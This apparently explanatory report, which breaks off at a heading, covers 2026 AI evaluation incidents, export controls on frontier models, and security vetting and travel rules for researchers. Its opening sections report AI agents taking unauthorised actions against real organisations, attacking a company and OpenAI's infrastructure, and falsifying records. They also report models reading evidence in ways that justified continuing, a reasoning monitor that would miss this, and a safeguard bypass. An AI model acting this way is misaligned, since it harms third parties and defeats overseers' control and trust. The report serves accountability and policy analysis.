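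Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, had provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked the connection carefully enough, and nobody was monitoring these runs in real time.

Staff would probably have missed the problem if they had read a sample of the transcripts afterwards, because it involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

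On 31 August Anthropic announced that external cyber evaluations had resumed under its new rules, less than six weeks after the halt. Reuters reported that internal evaluations had stopped only briefly. The halt also had a safety downside, since outside evaluators couldn't run these tests on unreleased models in the meantime.

Anthropic's first account left out a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff discovered it while collecting transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the original search had not found. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

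Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had said they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. To test this, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

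One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

### Irregular and the UK institute

Irregular also ran the test environments in two incidents beyond Anthropic's, one that Meta disclosed and one that OpenAI reported on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. One company's mistake can therefore affect several competing developers at once.

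Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one case in which its engineers invented a company name that matched a real web domain. It explains that such errors are hard to catch because evaluators typically have 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and ordinary security software flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

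These are real difficulties, but Irregular's account gives no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the fixes. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said an outside reader couldn't disprove anything in it, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. The account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one.

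The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed much more about its own failure. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so isolation hadn't failed. The weakness was in the scope, since nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The institute ended the tests, notified those affected and committed to an independent review. It said it had found no harm.

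### What METR could see at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

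OpenAI gave the investigators:

- 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full reasoning
- conversations with nine of its researchers

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so their findings depended on what the company supplied. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. These led the investigators to substantially revise their report. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They estimated that they now had a bit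 over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

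OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's investigation. METR also had no transcripts from the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' behaviour during the attack, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's explanation of why its staff didn't stop them.

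The investigators couldn't query the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model with small changes. That method later led Anthropic to revise its own explanation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report notes. It admits that, while revising the report after OpenAI's feedback, it considered whether a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its findings, but it negotiated some of the wording.

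### Can others check what a company withholds?

The strongest case for withholding results is that publishing some of them would make the danger worse. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

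Both reasons may be true, but the decision also suited the company's commercial interest, so outsiders can't easily tell how much safety had to do with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but disagreed with its view that they hadn't crossed its early warning threshold, saying they might already have done so. Readers have to weigh these two conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

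Anthropic found the fourth of the July incidents because it was preparing records for an outsider, and it withdrew its first explanation after studying the transcripts more closely. These corrections show that a careful company's first account can be wrong in ways that only the underlying records reveal. Because Anthropic made both corrections itself, they don't prove that publication would have been quicker.

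Delayed release works well when somebody can fix the problem. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic did something similar in July, when it held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It has since published the Mythos 5 transcript. Delay is less useful for a biological method, which nobody can patch, or for a flaw in a model with public weights.

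A different compromise for test questions is to publish a quarter of them as examples and keep the rest secret. In the earlier example, the model would score 100% on the 50 public questions and 40% on the 150 private ones, and the gap would reveal the leak.

Another option is to share full results with a small number of vetted bodies. Government institutes from several countries have run joint tests of AI agents to compare their methods. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and data leaks, and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. Irregular wants companies to agree on rules for sharing transcripts before an incident happens, which would save time during one. But a vetted body can provide an independent check only if it can publish its disagreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that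 Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it made no redactions. METR had stronger terms for its research-speed study, since it could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR has also called for independent investigations of serious incidents to look for root causes in a model's training. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the July incidents comes closer to this than OpenAI's did. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But both investigations began with a company's invitation. One critic of OpenAI's terms wants the law to require access after severe incidents, as in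 US air-crash investigations, so that a company couldn't refuse an investigator or choose the questions.

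## When can a researcher's nationality bar access?

A researcher who passes all of her employer's checks may still need the US government's permission to see part of her own work, because US export law covers information as well as goods and applies even within the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

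Defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have been subject to this rule for decades, as Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026). It became urgent for AI companies in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, access to two of its models.

### How a conversation becomes an export

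The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Before a company shows something to a colleague from abroad, it has to work through four questions:

1. **Is the information controlled?** The deemed-export rule covers source code and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS publishes a list of controlled items. Most research intended for open publication falls outside the rules.
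2. **Is the colleague a foreign person?** Under the regulations, US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons. Someone on a work or student visa is, even after ten years in the country.
3. **Is there a release?** Letting someone read a document or look at a screen counts if it reveals the technology, and so does explaining it aloud. The colleague doesn't have to take a copy.
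4. **Would sending the same information to the colleague's country require a licence?** The regulations go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

If the company needs a licence, it applies separately for each person and includes their résumé. Officials use the résumé to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere, and they can attach conditions to an approval. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Outside evaluations often last three weeks or less, so an evaluator who needs a licence could miss the whole evaluation.

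The State Department controls military technology under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Under these rules, every citizenship a person holds or has held counts, and the department has a standing policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

Suppose a model under test produces a controlled design, and one of these four employees reads it:

| Who reads the design | If it is civilian technology | If it is military technology |
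|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No export | No export |
| French citizen on a work visa | Export to France, and an exception may apply | Needs State Department permission |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese, on a work visa | Export to Canada | Export to Canada and China, normally refused |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Export to China, probably needs a licence | Export to China, normally refused |

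### Weights, answers and use

These rules are hard to apply to AI because a government could try to control a model's weights, its answers, or the ability to use it, and each has a different legal history.

The Biden administration tried to control weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. The rule added weights to the list of controlled items and introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips. It covered unpublished weights of models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. That much work would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second. The rule also extended US control to some weights produced abroad.

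Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. BIS left its older controls on chips in place and did not say what would replace the rule.

More than a year later, in June 2026, Reddie (2026) described the control on weights in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* as a licensing requirement that BIS was still not enforcing. An instruction to officials is easier to reverse than a formal repeal, so a company would be unwise to treat the control as gone.

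Khawam and Schnabel argue that some answers from frontier models are controlled technology under export law, even when the model itself is not, depending on what each answer contains. An evaluator who asks an unreleased model to help design a chemical weapon, for example, may receive controlled information. If she is a foreign person, her employer may have made an illegal export by letting her run the test, and neither she nor her employer can know until the answer appears. This is their reading of the law, and their article mentions no case in which the government has punished a company on this ground.

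The easiest case used to be a researcher who only used a model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

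### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that blocked most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected customers could use it. A researcher at Amazon reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the US government.

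On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy and described it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

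The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its own foreign employees lost access too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its other models were not affected.

Public accounts of the order used two terms. The letter, as Bloomberg quoted it, referred to a "foreign person", which under the usual definition excludes green-card holders. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", which includes them. An Indian engineer with a green card might therefore have been free to keep working under the first term but not the second.

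The order also affected safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Because the institute is a foreign government body and the wording Bloomberg quoted makes no exception for evaluators, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it check whether a repair to the safeguards worked.

Talks began within days, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor quotes in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

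Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the safer one. The government may simply have dealt first with the model that defenders of critical infrastructure wanted most, but the result was hard to justify on security grounds.

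Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these obligations or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026). The episode lasted 18 days. Because the settlement covered only these models, any company could receive a similar letter about its next model.

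### Why lawyers called the order novel

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in the National Law Review, called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Another firm, Mayer Brown, examined its legal basis in an article on Mondaq. The letter cited two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
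- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown first questions whether a whole model can be controlled as technology. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, but Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can't have referred to anything like Fable 5.

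The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's three advisory opinions. If Commerce is right about this, it could regulate many other online services with foreign users.

Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a power over exports to particular countries to require licences for exports to every country. Commerce could answer that Chinese intelligence officers can work through an account in Canada, but the order did not cover an account in Ohio, which they could also use.

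Mayer Brown accepted that Commerce had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. It also suggested a narrower reading, in which Commerce was reacting to those abilities rather than claiming power over AI models in general. BIS could settle the matter by publishing a control with technical thresholds, so that companies would know in advance which models need a licence.

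Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the court may have nothing left to decide, and the legal questions could remain open until the next order.

Anthropic objected mostly to the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in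 technical facts".

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the bypass, and the government never published its side. Even if the bypass was serious, the risk had little to do with nationality. A prompt that defeats a safeguard works for anyone who types it, so a ban on foreign users would have left American criminals free to use it. Anthropic's foreign engineers could also have done little extra damage with the bypass if their jobs already gave them access to less protected versions. The best explanation for the choice may be that export law let the government act within a day, without new legislation.

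### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries respond to export rules by writing a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. They rarely bar every foreign employee. BIS guidance lists six elements of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel think every frontier company should have a plan if its foreign employees might encounter controlled information.

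Suppose a company has 12 people who test models for biological and chemical dangers, and three of them are foreign persons. Most of their work, such as counting how often the model refuses a request, is unlikely to release anything controlled, so all 12 can do it. A few tests try to draw out detailed methods for making weapons. Under its access plan, the company would reserve those tests for people who may lawfully see the answers, and would name someone to decide which tests to restrict.

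An AI company also has to keep different records from a manufacturer. A manufacturer's controlled information sits in existing files, so it can log who opened each one. A model can produce controlled information on demand, so the two authors recommend logging prompts and answers. If a model unexpectedly gave one of the three foreign testers a controlled design, the log would show what she had seen, and the company could report it to the government. But the log would also contain the design, so the company would have to restrict access to it.

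Khawam and Schnabel want the depth of vetting to depend on how much harm a person's access could cause:

| Employee | Proposed checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most staff | Citizenship or immigration status, and a search of official lists of restricted people | A designer who works on the public website |
| Staff who query unreleased models or run weapons or cyber evaluations | The same, plus a review of contacts with certain countries | A member of the biological testing team |
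| The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards | All of this, plus closer scrutiny, which can include a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks | An engineer who maintains the servers that store the weights |

For the most sensitive jobs, companies could adapt the US government's security clearance guidelines, which weigh factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and money troubles.

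The review for the middle group comes from the arms regulations, under which nationality alone does not bar access. Employers instead look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and any other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

Reviewing a researcher's foreign ties is fairer than judging her by passport, but the two overlap. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents in Beijing every Sunday and visits each New Year has both regular travel and continuing contact. If reviewers count every such tie against her, they are in effect still screening by nationality, and the process takes longer. They need to distinguish ordinary family life from a connection that someone could exploit, which requires judgement and probably intelligence information that companies don't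 have.

False alarms are another reason to limit the deepest checks to a few jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 foreign employees, one of whom is a spy, and a review that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the company reviews all 1,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people and have a 90% chance of catching the spy. If it reviews only the 40 who can reach the most dangerous material, it will wrongly flag about two. The spy may be among the other 960, but those employees can steal much less.

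### California's screening law

State law can hinder deeper checks. Most frontier companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy.

Letting candidates see an investigator's report on them is a sensible protection for ordinary jobs, because a candidate who has been confused with someone of the same name can correct the mistake. But a spy who sees the report learns what the company knows and perhaps how it found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

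Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around this. The government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the information and send the company only a recommendation. Or Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in force for all other jobs.

Either solution would reduce the employee's protection. A company that receives only "not recommended" can't tell a well-founded warning from an error, and the employee may have no way to challenge it. A right of appeal to an official who can see the evidence would help, though the article doesn't propose one.

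### When vetting isn't enough

Vetting doesn't replace a licence, but Khawam and Schnabel expect a good control plan to confine licence applications to a small number of jobs.

Weapons-related evaluations are the hardest case for Chinese nationals. A company can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will count as civilian or military technology, and if it is military, the company normally can't get a licence. The two authors conclude that companies may have to bar Chinese nationals from certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but not from the models in general.

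Even this limited exclusion makes safety testing harder, because few people can design a good test of whether a model helps with weapons. If the best-qualified person on a team is a Chinese national, the company has to choose between a weaker test and a legal risk. She could write the scoring software or test harmless versions of the tasks, but she couldn't read the model's answers to the dangerous ones.

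### What Washington has offered

A week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs security agencies to help protect advanced AI. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, shared intelligence about threats, and joint exercises in which people and AI systems play the attacker.

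The agencies therefore had to develop partnerships, but they could choose whether to offer help with vetting, and companies did not have to accept it. The memorandum does not specify who would qualify, which databases the government would search or what it would tell the employer.

By December 2026, no agency appeared to have announced a vetting scheme. Some help with vetting may have begun in private, since neither side has much reason to advertise it. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force first met in October and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* mentions no committee on staff vetting.

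The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants government officials to help the builders and users of the most advanced AI data centres with staff screening, security design and monitoring. When screening staff, officials could search intelligence files that private vetters cannot access.

Administration officials had earlier considered a much harsher policy of barring foreign employees of US companies from frontier models altogether, according to a report by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI.

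### Should foreign staff be excluded?

People who want tighter rules point to the value of what these employees can access. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) compared laboratories working towards advanced AI to private nuclear facilities and argued that commercial companies can't be expected to defend themselves against state spies. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, said in October 2026 that a spy doesn't need to steal a model, because a company's research plans and the names of its partners are valuable too. She called for more federal oversight of foreign staff.

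In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from all 17 of the government's national laboratories. Their request did not cover AI companies. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that nobody can properly vet so many applicants.

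The senators' best argument is that even a loyal employee with family in China could be coerced. But a US citizen who was born in China and still has relatives there could be coerced too, and a citizenship ban would not cover them. A two-person rule for moving weights protects against coercion in both cases.

Recent criminal cases also give mixed support for nationality bans. Prosecutors described Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, as a Chinese national, so a ban on Chinese citizens would have kept him out of the job, along with every honest Chinese engineer at the company.

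In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had lived in the United States for more than ten years, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake the US in AI, but did not say a state was behind it.

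Alfozan has a green card, so he isn't a foreign person under the export rules. A ban on foreign persons or Chinese citizens would not have affected his access. A review of his contacts might have found his part-time work for a venture capital fund that promotes the technology industry in the Middle East. But many innocent people in Silicon Valley have similar ties, and the charges against him are only allegations.

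On the other side is the evidence that US laboratories depend on people from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite these figures, the first from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the others from MacroPolo's talent tracker:

| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the US were born or educated abroad |
| 2024 | 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had their first degree from China, up from 29% five years earlier |
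| Given as current in July 2026 | 72% of AI researchers educated in China work at US institutions |

These figures show that foreign talent matters to American AI research, but they don't show how many people an exclusion would remove. "Born or educated abroad" includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. If half of the 70% were citizens or permanent residents, a ban on foreign persons would affect 35% of leading researchers. A first degree from a Chinese university doesn't establish citizenship either. The figures also cover the whole field, because AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff.

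Even a much smaller loss could hurt, especially if the people lost had rare skills. China recruits AI researchers through state programmes such as Qiming, including people with no previous ties to the country. A researcher whom a US company dismisses because of her nationality still knows its methods, and a Chinese competitor's offer may be among her best. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship, which would exempt them from the deemed-export rules. OpenAI competes for these workers, so it has a commercial reason to take this position.

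## What rules follow researchers when they travel?

A researcher who is allowed to open files in San Francisco may not be allowed to open them in a hotel abroad, because travel adds risks. Border officers can search her devices or copy the data on them, a login from another country can count as an export, and someone can pressure or detain her where her employer can't help.

Friendly countries search devices too. US customs officers can search a phone or laptop at the border without a warrant. British police can stop travellers at a port or airport, without suspicion, to find out whether they are working for a hostile state, and can copy data from their devices. A London evaluator who flies to Boston and back is subject to both powers.

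Remote logins are harder to judge. Under US export rules, sending controlled technology out of the country is an export even if it goes to the company's own employee. If an employee logs in from abroad and opens a controlled design, her employer may have exported it. An exception covers many business trips if the employee protects the data, but it excludes some technologies and countries. Querying a model is less likely to count as an export, given the Commerce Department's older advice on remote use, unless the model's output contains controlled technology.

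China's Export Control Law also covers conversations. It includes technical data, and it applies whenever a Chinese citizen provides a controlled item to a foreign person. A Chinese engineer could therefore break it by explaining a controlled design to a foreigner at a conference in Vienna.

Detention is rarer but more serious. In July 2025, Chinese authorities stopped a US federal employee and a Wells Fargo banker from leaving the country, though neither faced criminal charges, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026).

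### The usual precautions

Official guidance in the United States, Britain and Australia recommends broadly similar precautions, and many universities have adopted some of them. In order, they are:

1. Notice or approval. The researcher tells her employer where she is going, whom she will meet and what she will take. Americans with a security clearance also have to report private trips abroad in advance and get approval.
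2. A briefing. Someone explains the local laws, the likely approaches and whom to call. Britain's Trusted Research guidance, which the government wrote for academics, encourages them to decide before a conference what they can share.
3. A loaned device. For high-risk countries, Australia's Information Security Manual recommends new accounts and devices from a pool that staff use only for such trips. Many US universities lend clean laptops.
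4. Less remote access, or none. The employer switches off any account she won't need.
5. Reports of contacts and incidents. She reports unusual questions, and any occasion when an official took her device out of sight or made her unlock it. US counter-intelligence advice is to assume that the official copied it.
6. Inspection on return. The employer wipes the device, changes the passwords she used and watches her accounts for signs of intrusion.

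Lawyers are now giving Chinese companies similar advice. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) recommends pre-departure checks suited to the employee's job, with written records and clear limits on what the traveller may discuss. It also recommends that companies check whether cloud storage, remote access, a conversation or a portable device could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

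None of this shows what AI companies or safety institutes require of their own staff. Anthropic's published list of ten security controls has no travel rule, though one control blocks sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which would affect travellers. The top levels of RAND's benchmarks for protecting know-how limit researchers' travel, but no company has to follow them.

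### An invitation to a high-risk country

Suppose an American evaluator at a nonprofit has access to an unreleased model for three weeks. A university invites her to speak at a conference in a country that her employer classes as high-risk, and the trip would take up the second week. She has no security clearance. Her employer could handle the trip like this:

| Stage | Decision | Where the rule comes from |
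|---|---|---|
| Request | The employer approves a talk about her published work | Employment contract |
| Slides | A colleague removes an unpublished result about the model | Contract with the developer, and export law if the result is controlled |
| Briefing | She spends an hour with the security team | Employer's policy, or just custom |
| Devices | She takes a loaned laptop and phone with her slides and a temporary email account | Employer's policy, and export law if a device would carry controlled technology |
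| Remote access | The developer suspends her account until she is back | Contract with the developer |
| Arrival | A border officer orders her to unlock the laptop, and she does | Local law |
| Reception | A stranger asks who else is testing the model. She declines to answer and reports the question | Contract for her silence, policy or custom for the report |
| Return | The employer wipes the laptop, and her access resumes a day later | Employer's policy |

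Most of these travel rules come from contracts and employer policy. An employer could drop the briefing or the loaned laptop without breaking any law, as long as nothing export-controlled leaves the country. A researcher with a security clearance, however, would have a legal duty to report the trip.

Suspending her account disrupts her work the most, because she would lose six of her 15 working days of access (40%), five to the trip and one to the inspection. The employer could ask the developer for a longer evaluation, but evaluators often can't get one. It could also have a colleague do her share of the work, or ask the organisers to let her speak by video. A video talk would keep her and her devices away from the border, but export law would still apply to what she says, and she would miss the informal conversations that make conferences worthwhile.

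Leaving the account open with fewer permissions would be a poor compromise here, because anyone who tampered with the laptop at the border could use whatever access she still had. For a trip to a low-risk country, the employer could reasonably leave her ordinary email on and suspend only her access to the model.

These precautions protect the model better than they protect her. If officials detain her and demand that she log in, she won't be able to because her account is suspended, but they may not believe her. She also remembers what she has seen. She should therefore be free to turn down the invitation without harm to her career, and the briefing should include what to do if someone threatens her or her family.

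The decision changes again if the evaluator is a Chinese citizen living in the United States and the conference is in Shenzhen. Her main risk is that her own government might not let her leave, and a loaned laptop would not reduce that risk.

### How China's travel controls grew

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. Since 2025 it has reportedly extended such controls to private AI companies. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from people whom journalists haven't named:

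| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Exit bar on two founders of the AI company Manus | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval before foreign trips for selected staff of private AI firms | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for certain breaches of technology-export rules | Published law |
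| 28 September 2026 | Approval for some of their relatives too | Unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI models, with registration required at once | Published notice |

The dates for entries based on unnamed sources show only when the news came out, except in the Manus case, where the bar also reportedly began in March.

The Wall Street Journal revealed China's 2025 advice that its AI leaders avoid travelling to the US. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relays the two reported reasons, that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress and that the US might detain executives as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at the US government's request. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*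 describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, not an official ban. People who went anyway reportedly had to give detailed accounts of their contacts when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. At this stage China's approach still resembled the briefing and reporting steps an employer might use.

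By May 2026, China required selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but didn't need approval. The report doesn't establish how many people now need approval, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to Bloomberg's questions.

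The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* goes further and claims that engineers are handing their passports to their employers because their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. It says the practice began at DeepSeek in March 2026, shortly after the company's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, but R1 came out in January 2025, so the year is probably wrong. The article credits Bloomberg for its account of the wider practice, but the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times mentions travel approvals, not surrendered passports, at private firms. The evidence for the approvals is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for surrendered passports, though both claims depend on anonymous sources.

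Since September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed Beijing's permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already notified several people. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the relatives of everyone on the list.

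### The Manus founders

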